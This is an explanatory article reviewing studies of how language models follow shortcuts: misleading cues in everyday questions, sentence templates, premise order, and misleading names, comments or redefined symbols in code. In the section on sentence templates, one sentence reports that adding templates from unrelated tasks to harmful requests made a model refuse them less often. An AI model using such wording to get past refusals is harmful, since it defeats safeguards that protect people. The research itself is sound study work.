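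The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) measures how common such errors are, using 500 prompts about everyday decisions. On the 142 basic prompts with a hidden requirement, 14 models averaged 84% accuracy. When the requirement was that something be present at the destination, as with the car, the average was 62%, and GPT-5.4 scored 61%. Accuracy also rose as the misleading cue got weaker. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, it was 70% with a strong cue, 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one.

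A model could do well on these prompts by always choosing the cautious option. HOB includes versions without the requirement, but they often differ from the originals in other ways, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs were close enough to count as minimal pairs. CORE-100 was built to address this, with 100 scenarios in which a small edit removes the requirement and reverses the better choice. In one scenario, the edit substitutes a lamp for a couch that is too heavy to carry.

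The table shows how often some of the ten models, tested in July 2026, chose the option that the requirement calls for:

| | Requirement applies (%) | Requirement removed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

A perfect model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. The human result somewhat overstates human accuracy, because the scenarios were chosen partly using the same ratings.

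All ten models acted on an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the same option after the edit removed the reason for choosing it.

The original error still occurs, however. On questions where something had to be present at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of its answers. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the ten models recommended driving 46% of the time on average.

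Explicit hints helped the models that often missed requirements. Stating the requirement improved Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points compared with adding an irrelevant clause of similar length. The gain was 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B and at most 7 for most of the others. These gains don't show whether a model already knew the missing fact, because the hint supplies it.

Instructions to reason were less effective. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models: think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break down the goal. Of the twelve combinations, only DeepSeek R1 with the goal breakdown showed a statistically reliable improvement in the difference between the two columns, a gain of 4 points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it apply absent requirements 5 points more often and barely changed how often it applied real ones.

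### Known numbers that models do not use

The car wash experiments measure a model's knowledge indirectly, through changes in its preferences. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested that knowledge separately in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked ten models to compare things such as the lengths of two rivers, and in other prompts asked for each river's length. A model that gives a larger number for the Nile but picks the Danube as the longer river has failed to use its own estimates.

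The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and compared items on ten properties, including city populations and mountain heights. Ranking the items by the numbers a model gave for them produced the right answer considerably more often than asking the model to compare them directly. The smallest models were barely better than chance at direct comparison. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were worse at comparing, so lack of knowledge does not explain their errors.

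Lehmann and colleagues examined three cues: which item the question mentions first, which is more popular, and how closely each name is associated with words such as "longest". More popular items are often larger, so they selected a subset of questions in which each cue pointed to the correct answer half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. They then compared accuracy when each cue pointed to the correct answer and when it pointed to the wrong one.

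Mention order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model chose more often. Accuracy was 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when popularity pointed to the correct answer, and about 1.05 to 1.15 times as high when word association did. Popularity fits the definition of a shortcut well, because famous mountains and cities tend to be large. It is less clear that mention order fits, since there is no obvious reason why the first river in a question would usually be the longer or shorter one.

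Larger models made better use of their numbers. The 32B models were more likely to base their answers on the numbers when the two values were far apart, where even a rough estimate is reliable. The smallest models showed almost no such tendency.

Reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points. It raised the rate at which their answers agreed with their own numbers by about as much, but some contradictions remained. In a sample of the reasoning texts, the model often seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. In other texts, the numbers differed from those the model gave when asked directly, so some of the remaining contradictions may come from unstable knowledge. In preliminary tests, solved examples in the prompt also reduced some of the biases without removing them.

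### Familiar sentence patterns

A language model can rely on a sentence's grammatical pattern even when the words should change the answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (*Learning the Wrong Lessons*, 2025) call a recurring sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. In their main example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but makes no sense.

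To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned three sizes of the OLMo-2 model on facts from Wikipedia, using a different template for each type of fact. Facts about countries, for example, took a form like "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", where the model had to supply Y. They then changed the wording and measured how often the model still gave the answer it had learned:

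| Wording | OLMo-2 1B (%) | OLMo-2 7B (%) | OLMo-2 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Synonyms, same template | 91 | 91 | 93 |
| Antonyms, same template | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Random words, same template | 24 | 22 | 13 |
| Paraphrase, different template | 53 | 75 | 84 |
| Training wording for another type of fact | 42 | 51 | 40 |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference to the models' answers, so the answers depended little on the sentence's claim about X and Y. But random words usually prevented the learned answer, even though the template was the same. A familiar template alone was therefore seldom enough to produce the learned answer, and the Paris example is not typical.

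The last row shows that the models often failed to produce a fact they had learned when it appeared in the wrong template. This is less clearly a mistake. The training sentences state only that two things are connected, so the template may be the only indication of whether the model should supply, say, a person's birthplace or occupation. Relying on the template would then be a reasonable inference rather than a shortcut.

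Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models without further training. They counted a template as familiar for an item if the model had answered that item correctly with the original wording. On a sentiment task reworded with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with familiar templates and 36% with the others. Part of this gap comes from the method, because rewording a successful prompt will generally work better than rewording a failed one, whatever the reason for the failure.

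The researchers call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the relevant data. They did not test reasoning models. In a separate experiment, adding templates from unrelated tasks to harmful requests often made OLMo-2-7B less likely to refuse them.

### The order of premises

Logical premises support the same conclusion in any order. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order affects language models' reasoning. They gave models rules with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked for a step-by-step proof. In the forward order, the rules appeared in the same sequence as in the proof.

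On problems that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo gave a valid proof 96.5% of the time in the forward order and 76% to 84.5% of the time in four other orders. PaLM 2-L fell from 88% to as low as 57.5%, and GPT-3.5-turbo from 30% to 2% or less. These drops occurred even though the models had all the necessary information and every prompt asked them to write out the steps.

One possible reason, based on the errors, is that the models tended to apply the rules in the order they were listed. When the next rule did not yet apply, they sometimes invented the fact it needed. GPT-4-turbo invented facts in 1.5% of the forward-order problems and in 10% to 12.5% of problems with other orders. The tendency to follow the listed order may come from a learned prior that text presents steps in the order they are used, although Chen and colleagues point out that the models' left-to-right text generation could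 also be the cause.

Similar errors appeared in school mathematics. In one problem, Thomas withdraws fifty $20 bills, loses ten on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. He ends up with 240 bills. When the sentence about the loss came last, a model subtracted the ten bills at the end and answered 290, although the text still said he lost them on the way home.

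Across 220 such problems, reordering lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 94% to 85%. An ordinary reordering would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers searched for orderings that made a model fail and kept those that left the correct answer unchanged.

Later results are mixed. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) reports that shuffling a set of arguments lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score but raised GPT-4o's. In one example, GPT-4o worked through the arguments from top to bottom in both orders, and the shuffled order happened to lead it to the right answer.

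In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the people at the two ends of the line. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. The original statements were already in random order, so reshuffling could not remove a helpful order, and the result does not contradict the earlier finding.

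Wording mattered more. Rewriting every statement in the opposite form, such as "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93% to 71%. The model then answered "yes" 78% of the time, although half of the correct answers were "no".

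More reasoning nearly eliminated the errors in lines of up to 1,024 people. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 77% on the original statements and 83% on an equivalent version that reversed some statements and reshuffled them all. With high reasoning effort, it scored over 99% on both. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original version and 65% on the equivalent one with high effort. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the statements in that test, so the longer line may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

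## Code with its names removed or made misleading

Renaming variables and functions in code allows a cleaner experiment than rewording English sentences, because consistent renaming does not change the correct answers to questions about what the program does. Researchers ask a model the same question about a working program and a renamed version of it. If accuracy drops when the names are replaced with placeholders such as `var0`, the original names were helping the model. Misleading names suggest a wrong answer, which creates the conflict between names and program behavior that a test for shortcuts needs.

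Shen and colleagues call their version of this experiment Face/Off. It replaces names with similar words, with placeholders, or with names from another, randomly chosen program, which they call the donor. They assign donor names to identifiers of the same kind in order of appearance, so the donor's function name becomes the new function name. They rename only what the snippet itself defines, because renaming a call to an outside function could change what the code does. They also compare the syntax trees of the two versions to check that only the names have changed.

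### One function under three sets of names

One of their examples computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, which is the average distance of the numbers from their mean. Below are the original, a version with placeholders, and a version with names from a function that counts even and odd numbers:

```python
def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers):
    mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
    return sum(abs(x - mean) for x in numbers) / len(numbers)

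def func0(para0):
    var0 = sum(para0) / len(para0)
    return sum(abs(x - var0) for x in para0) / len(para0)

def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
    return sum(abs(x - even_count) for x in num) / len(num)
```

All three return 1.0 for the list [1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0]. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the beginning of each version and asked it to write the rest. It completed the first two correctly. For the third, it wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference, which is 0 for this list. They also swapped the names `mean` and `mean_absolute_deviation` in the original, so that the variable holding the average had the name of the final result. The model returned that variable, which gives 2.5.

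This is not a clear case of a shortcut, because a function that begins by averaging a list could go on to do many things, and its name is reasonable evidence about the missing lines. It is more surprising that GPT-3.5-turbo arrived at the mean absolute deviation when the names were placeholders. It may have recognised the problem, which comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of small Python exercises. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen benchmark problems in training.

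The same pattern held across the HumanEval problems. With misleading names, the share of completions that passed the tests fell by 11 to 29 percentage points in four models. With placeholders, it fell by at most 4 points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better than with the original names.

### Choosing between two descriptions

Other Face/Off tasks show the model a whole snippet. In one, the model decides whether a short description fits a function. The 600 functions come from CodeSearchNet, a collection of public code with its documentation. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88% with the original names to 80% with placeholders and 68% with misleading names. It mostly erred by rejecting true descriptions, accepting 77% of them with the original names and 39% with misleading ones.

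Some of those rejections are defensible. If a function called `even_odd_count` comes with a description of the mean absolute deviation, something is wrong, and a careful reviewer might also say that the two don't match. Shen and colleagues therefore ran a directional test in which the model sees the description of the actual program beside the donor's description and has to choose one. The table shows how often each model chose correctly:

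| Names | GPT-3.5-turbo (%) | LLaMA3-70B (%) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.84 | 98.63 | 98.98 | 98.98 |
| Placeholders | 81.35 | 98.63 | 98.63 | 98.98 |
| Misleading | 52.39 | 73.27 | 78.66 | 76.11 |

With placeholders instead of names, the three stronger models still chose the correct description about 99% of the time, but misleading names led them to choose the donor's description in 21% to 27% of cases. Because the models did so well with placeholders, neither renaming itself nor an inability to identify the right description from the remaining code explains these errors.

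The models still relied partly on the code. A model that used only the names would have chosen the donor's description nearly every time and scored close to 0% in the last row. The stronger models chose the description that matched the code about three times out of four, while GPT-3.5-turbo did so about half the time.

When a model must choose between the correct description and the donor's, every error favours the donor, even if the contradictory code has merely confused the model. Shen and colleagues also compared summaries that models wrote in their own words with several descriptions, which helps distinguish confusion from the influence of the names. The summaries of misnamed code resembled the donor's description more than they resembled an unrelated one, but they resembled the correct description most, so the misleading names shifted the summaries only part of the way towards the donor's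 description.

Replacing only the function's name lowered summary quality more than replacing one parameter or one local variable, even though the function's name appeared only about once per snippet and a parameter about three times. This makes sense if models use names as people do, because a function's name usually describes the whole function. But function names also differ from the other names in position and scope, and the experiment did not separate these factors.

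Names also affected code search, where a model ranks snippets by how well they fit a query. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct snippet, so 100% means the correct snippet always came first. The score of CodeBERT, a small model trained on code and its documentation, fell from 93% with original names to 37% with misleading ones. GraphCodeBERT, which has the same architecture but also receives information about where each variable's value comes from, fell from 94% to 46%. This information about program structure helped a little, but the model still relied heavily on names.

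In an exploratory test, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for one-sentence summaries of code and scored each summary by the words it shared, in the same order, with a reference description. Summaries of intact code scored 18.8 with its original names, 15.0 with placeholders and 12.8 with misleading names. When the code kept its original names but all its symbols were put in random order, the summaries also scored 15.0, so scrambling the code lowered the score about as much as replacing its names with placeholders. As with the shuffled sentences discussed earlier, this reveals little about whether the model can use structure, because a rough summary often needs only the topic. The researchers did not see a comparable pattern on other tasks.

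Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to names. Inserting an unused block of code without changing any of the original names lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching descriptions from 78% to 64%. The other three models lost at most 1 point. Researchers who measured only how much accuracy fell after a change could mistake this kind of fragility for reliance on names.

Face/Off appeared in September 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. Face/Off also tested warnings in the prompt and further training, which narrowed the gap between original and misleading names but did not close it.

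### When nearby code settles the answer

Descriptions of code depend partly on the programmer's purpose, which names often show better than anything else in the code. To test whether names matter as much when the answer doesn't depend on purpose, Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a single variable, such as a list, a number or a piece of text. They selected 317 variables whose types followed from nearby code. For example, a variable that starts as `[]` is a list, whatever its name.

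They then renamed only that variable, either to a placeholder or to a real name that usually goes with a different type:

| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Placeholder | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Misleading | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

No change to the original names made a statistically reliable difference. The only reliable difference was that GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with placeholders, contrary to expectation. These models evidently did not always rely on names, which hardly mattered when an assignment or operation a few lines away determined the answer.

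The comparison with the description tasks is inexact because the researchers changed only one name here, whereas the description tasks involved changing every name that the snippet defined. Most of the variables also had simple types, which made the questions easy. A harder test would change every name and ask for something that depends on the whole program, such as its output.

### Summaries without names

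Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested larger models than those in Face/Off, on both summarising code and predicting its output. Their first dataset, ClassEval, contains Python classes with descriptive names, including one that implements Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game when the class had its original names. After the names were changed, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

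GPT-4o's class summaries averaged 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them. DeepSeek V3 lost the least of the four models, falling from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution. However, the grading alone is unlikely to explain its drop of nearly 29 points.

Renaming made little difference to summaries of programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of solutions to programming puzzles. GPT-4o's score fell from 73.4 to 70.1. Variable names in these programs are typically one or two letters long, so renaming removes less information, and a program's purpose is often clear from its algorithm. For example, one function turns a string into a palindrome by comparing letters from both ends, and the models described it correctly whatever names it used.

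The drop on ClassEval is therefore partly due to lost information rather than a shortcut, because a model cannot recover a purpose that only the names expressed. Wrong names can also cause problems, because they can survive when a model rewrites obfuscated code in readable form.

### Predicting outputs after renaming

A program's output doesn't depend on what its author meant it to do, so a model that followed the code would predict the output equally well whatever names the code used. Le and colleagues tested this on 37 of the more complex ClassEval programs and 96 programs from LiveCodeBench. They prompted the models to simulate each program step by step.

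They used four kinds of names. Besides placeholders, they tried strings of near-identical characters that are hard to tell apart, terms from unrelated fields such as `adrenaline_fd`, and misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs on the LiveCodeBench programs:

| Names | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen3-Coder 480B (%) | DeepSeek V3 (%) | Llama 4 Maverick (%) |
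|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 80.2 |
| Placeholders | 75.5 | 94.5 | 98.6 | 65.3 |
| Lookalike strings | 68.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 56.4 |
| Unrelated terms | 72.1 | 89.7 | 98.6 | 63.9 |
| Misleading | 82.3 | 93.8 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

Every kind of renaming lowered every model's accuracy, and Le and colleagues conclude that models rely on names even in a task that should not need them. But in all four models, misleading names lowered accuracy less than lookalike strings did, and GPT-4o's accuracy stayed almost the same with misleading names. If the models had been answering from the names, misleading names should have lowered accuracy the most. Lookalike strings cause a different problem, since a model or a person who confuses two variables will make mistakes even when following the code faithfully.

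The results on the 37 ClassEval programs are less consistent. Of the four changes, misleading names lowered Qwen3-Coder's score the most, from 92.6% to 83.7%, but they lowered DeepSeek V3's by only about 1 point. Llama 4 Maverick did better with placeholders than with the original names. Each program accounts for almost 3 points, so many of the differences could easily be due to chance.

Le and colleagues also checked whether some of the correct answers came from memory. They used GPT-4o to write new inputs for which the programs' outputs differ from the published ones, and left out programs with only a few possible outputs. A model that answers a new input with the published output has probably recalled it. On LiveCodeBench programs with their original names, GPT-4o did this 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick 9 times. With misleading names, the counts fell to 2 and 3, respectively. DeepSeek V3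 never did it on these programs.

Recall could explain some of the accuracy that GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick lost after renaming. If so, their original scores overstated how well they could execute code. DeepSeek V3, which showed no sign of recall, lost less than 1 point with placeholder names. Three models are too few to establish a link between recall and the lost accuracy, but the check suggests that the drops may have more than one cause.

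*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced names with the same placeholders in two datasets. LiveCodeBench functions have meaningful names, usually taken from the puzzle. The functions in CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python programs that a language model wrote, are all called `f`. When 17 models had to answer without reasoning first, renaming lowered their accuracy by an average of 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.4 on CRUXEval. Names thus helped more where they were meaningful, though the models could have been either reading the names or recognising the puzzle. The drop on LiveCodeBench was large even for some of the better models, at 17 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16 for DeepSeek-V3.

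These experiments change only names that have no fixed meaning in Python. The next section covers a different test, swapping the names of built-in functions, which changes the meaning of names that Python defines.

### GPT-5.2 and the limits of a renaming test

GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is among the newest models in these studies and had one of the largest drops. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in the CRUXEval programs with common ones from 50 popular Python projects and tested 14 models on the result. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.24% to 75.75%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from the same starting score to only 98.37%.

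This result alone would suggest that GPT-5.2 depends heavily on names, but Spiess and colleagues also tested changes that left the names alone. They edited the code without changing its behaviour, by swapping operands, exchanging blocks of code, converting between `for` and `while` loops, and inserting unused code. They report these edits only together, so the effect of each is unknown. In a separate experiment, they changed only the inputs. Finally, they changed only the prompt, asking the models to pay attention to types and to report any exception (the error Python raises when code cannot continue).

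| | GPT-5.2 (%) | GPT-5 Nano (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2 | 97.2 | 99.2 |
| New names | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Edited code | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |
| New inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| New prompt only | 76.2 | 97.1 | 99.4 |

The last two rows cover 684 of the 800 programs, on which the original scores were almost the same. GPT-5.2 lost 20 to 23 points whatever the researchers changed, even when they left the program and the input alone, so its drop under new names is very weak evidence about the effect of names. The CRUXEval functions already had uninformative names, and the random replacements seldom suggested a particular wrong output.

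Memorisation is one possible explanation. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, and a model that had memorised its answers would do very well on the original questions and worse after almost any change. This fits the results on the new inputs, where GPT-5.2 answered all ten correctly for only 56% of the programs, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Pro. But the new prompt used the same programs and inputs, so a memorised answer should have been correct there too, unless the memorisation depended on the exact prompt. Spiess and colleagues did not test for memorisation, which they could have done by checking how often GPT-5.2 gave the old outputs for the new inputs, as Le and colleagues did for GPT-4o.

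The amount of reasoning may also matter. Spiess and colleagues used GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro with default settings and do not report how much each model reasoned before it answered. If GPT-5.2 reasoned less than the other two by default, it could score below the much smaller GPT-5 Nano without being the weaker model. But that alone would not explain the 99% on the original questions. A convincing test would repeat every row with the reasoning setting fixed.

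GPT-5.2 was also unusually sensitive to instructions. Some of the new inputs made programs raise an exception, which the original prompt never mentioned as a possible answer. GPT-5.2 identified the right exception in 15% of these cases, and in 81% after the prompt mentioned exceptions. The longer prompt also made it predict exceptions that did not occur, but this happened in only about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly, so most of its losses remain unexplained.

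All 11 open-weight models in the study, each with 14 billion parameters or fewer, did worse after renaming. Their scores fell by an average of 3 points, though the drop was statistically reliable in only four models. *CodeCrash* found effects of this size for the same programs.

### Misleading comments

Comments, like names, have no effect on what a program does but usually describe it accurately. Lam and colleagues added false ones to the CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench programs. Some were generic remarks that contradicted the code, placed beside loops, conditions and return statements. Others were plausible but incorrect hints about the program's behaviour. The researchers also put false remarks in print statements, which Python executes without changing the value a function returns.

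The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the 17 models when they answered directly:

| Change | CRUXEval (points) | LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders for names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Incorrect hints | 7.1 | 17.8 |

False comments lowered scores more than replacing names with placeholders did on both datasets. The comparison is uneven because the comments were misleading, while the placeholders were only uninformative. Still, the drop from false comments shows that the models gave weight to text that could not affect the answer. Telling them to ignore comments made almost no difference when they answered directly. On LiveCodeBench programs with false comments, GPT-4o scored 45.7% without this instruction and 45.9% with it.

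Reasoning step by step helped more. With incorrect hints, the models lost an average of 20% of their original score when they answered directly and 6% when they reasoned first. With false print statements, the loss fell only from 24% to 20%. A model tracing a program has to mention its print statements, and Lam and colleagues found that the false text often ended up in the reasoning.

Most of the changes had little effect on three models trained to reason at length before answering, but incorrect hints affected them differently. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about 1 point or less on LiveCodeBench, while OpenAI's o3-mini lost 20 points at low reasoning effort and 28 at high effort. More reasoning did not protect o3-mini, and may have given it more opportunity to reconsider a correct answer. Although QwQ-32B stayed accurate, its reasoning on LiveCodeBench more than doubled in length, and in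 4 of the 479 problems it fell into loops of self-checking. In one of these, it worked out the correct output, then kept returning to the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

When Lam and colleagues gave models an output and asked for an input that would produce it, false comments increased accuracy by an average of 4% relative to the original. Many inputs can be correct in this task, and the researchers explain that the comments encouraged models to skip parts of the code and choose a simple input, which often happened to work. Checking only for a drop in accuracy can therefore miss a model's reliance on misleading cues.

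### People reading the same programs

Misleading names might be hard for any reader. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked people to predict the outputs of programs with uninformative names, misleading names or rearranged control flow. These changes generally slowed participants and tended to reduce their accuracy, but stronger obfuscation did not always make a program harder. The researchers suggest that stronger obfuscation pushed people from quick guesses towards slower, more deliberate reasoning.

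In June 2026, a follow-up study gave the same programs to language models. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared seven models of at most 8 billion parameters with the 50 computer science students from the earlier experiment. The material consisted of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. The table shows the two most accurate models and the students, whom the researchers grouped by programming experience:

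| | Original names (%) | Uninformative names (%) | Misleading names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Least experienced | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Most experienced | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

Both models were about as accurate with uninformative names as with the originals, but lost 11 to 12 points with misleading ones. This is consistent with the models being able to follow the code without help from names but still being influenced by names that contradicted it. For the 7B model, most of the loss came from JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. In Python it fell only from 70% to 65%, so the effect depended on more than the names.

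The least experienced students lost about 8 points under misleading names, but no more than under uninformative ones. The most experienced students improved by 15 points. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experts rely on structure, and note that none of the models improved in the same way. However, these experts were also undergraduates, and judging by the percentages, their 55.6% score appears to rest on only about 27 answers, so the gain could be chance.

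The accuracy levels are even less comparable. Each student read a program and answered, while each model's score is an average over 25 passes with different prompts. Some of those prompts discouraged reasoning or cut it short, so the scores do not represent the models' best performance.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also tested whether the same items were difficult for the models and the students. Across the original and altered programs, the accuracy of the four models trained to reason correlated moderately with the students' accuracy (coefficients from 0.30 to 0.47). The other three models showed almost no correlation. A correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the models and students made errors for the same reasons, since a long or intricate program is hard for anyone, whatever its variables are called.

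## Programs that give familiar symbols new meanings

A programmer can give a familiar name or symbol a new meaning. Python lets programmers redefine built-in functions such as `len`, and many languages let them redefine operators such as `+`. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, give the example of a Python class in which `+` subtracts, so if `a` holds 10 and `b` holds 3, `a + b` gives 7. A model that relies on its learned prior that `+` means addition will answer 13.

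Redefining a familiar symbol such as `+` tests a model harder than giving a function a misleading name. A model can avoid being misled by the name `compute_max` by following the function's code line by line. When the symbols in the code are redefined, a model that gives them their usual meanings will be wrong even if it traces every line.

### Swapping two built-in functions

The first line of this program, adapted from an example by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, exchanges `len`, which normally returns the length of something, and `print`, which normally displays it:

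```python
len, print = print, len

def show_size(x):
    "Display how many items x contains"
    len(print(x))
```

The function is correct. Given the list [3, 5, 2], `print(x)` now returns 3, and `len` displays it. The usual version, `print(len(x))`, would raise an exception because `len(x)` would display the list and return `None`, Python's empty value, which has no length for `print` to return.

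In 2023, Miceli-Barone and colleagues built 1,000 tests like this from functions in public GitHub repositories. Each function came with a short description and used at least two built-in functions. The prompt contained a line that swapped two built-ins, followed by the function's first line and description. The researchers then compared the probabilities that a model gave to two ways of completing the function:

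d = log p(original body | prompt) − log p(corrected body | prompt)

The original body does not account for the swap, so it is wrong. The corrected body is the same code with the two names exchanged. A positive d means the model prefers the wrong body.

Every completion model preferred the wrong body every time, scoring 0% accuracy. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the errors were systematic. The tests covered several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, Meta's OPT and Salesforce's CodeGen.

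In the OPT and GPT-3 families, larger models preferred the wrong body more strongly, whereas performance usually improves with size. CodeGen's results mostly changed little with size, and Codex improved, though only two Codex models were available. The CodeGen models with extra Python training did worse than the models they were based on, which is consistent with the idea that more exposure to ordinary Python strengthens the prior toward symbols' usual meanings.

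For chat models, which did not report probabilities, the researchers put both versions of the program in one message and asked which was correct. Anthropic's two models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did so in less than 4%. In a few longer conversations, GPT-4 failed to write the right code even after the researchers hinted at the solution.

However, the wrong body was always the original text of a public function, so the models may have seen it in training. Recall could therefore contribute to the low accuracy, and also to the trend with size, because larger models tend to memorise more. The chat test has the same confound, since one of the two programs was nearly identical to published code and the other looked odd.

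Even a model that hasn't memorised the code may favour `print(len(x))`, because it is far more common in Python than `len(print(x))`. A model might have a d of 20 without the swap line and 8 with it. The line would have affected its predictions, but not enough to avoid counting as wrong, much as most models in the car wash experiments gave the need for a car some weight but not enough. Larger models are also likely to be more certain about ordinary code even without the swap line, so a higher d doesn't show that the line affects them less. Measuring d with and without the line would show how large its effect is, and using newly written functions would rule out recall.

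### Supplying the rules of the language

In PLSemanticsBench, Thimmaiah and colleagues ask models to work out the final value of every variable in a program. The programs are in C*, a small C-like language with integer variables, arithmetic, comparisons, `if` and `while`. In the prompt, they give the model formal rules for executing every part of the language and tell it to use only those rules. The rule for addition, for instance, replaces v₁ + v₂ with v₃, where v₃ is the sum of v₁ and v₂. Redefining v₃ as v₁ minus v₂ makes `+` mean subtraction.

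The benchmark changes the language in two ways. KeywordSwap exchanges the meanings of `+` and `-`, `*` and `/`, `<` and `>`, `<=` and `>=`, `==` and `!=`, and "and" and "or". KeywordObf instead replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen. The table shows how this would affect a single line when `a` is 7 and `b` is 2, with a star as the unfamiliar symbol:

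| Rules | Line of code | Meaning under the rules | Correct value of `c` | Value suggested by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | `c = (a + b)` | addition | 9 | 9 |
| KeywordSwap | `c = (a + b)` | subtraction | 5 | 9 |
| KeywordObf | `c = (a ★ b)` | addition | 9 | none |

Only KeywordSwap's rules conflict with what a model already expects the symbols to mean. A model can succeed under the standard rules without reading them, and GPT-5-mini got every program right when the prompt contained no rules. KeywordObf tests whether a model can follow rules for symbols it has no expectations about.

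The models had a fair opportunity to notice the swap. In a separate multiple-choice test, most of them matched formal rules, including the swapped ones, to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly. Each prompt also contained a solved example that added 10 and 23 with whichever symbol stood for addition, so under KeywordSwap it showed `a - b` producing 33.

### Results on short programs

The table shows, for some of the 11 models, the percentage of 162 human-written programs in which the model got every variable right. The programs had a median length of 19 lines, and their variables had random names. The first number in each cell is for rules written in K semantics, which has 36 rules. The second is for small-step semantics, which divides the same calculations into finer steps and has 78.

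| Model | Standard | KeywordSwap | KeywordObf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct | 29 / 25 | 4 / 5 | 12 / 12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, step by step | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
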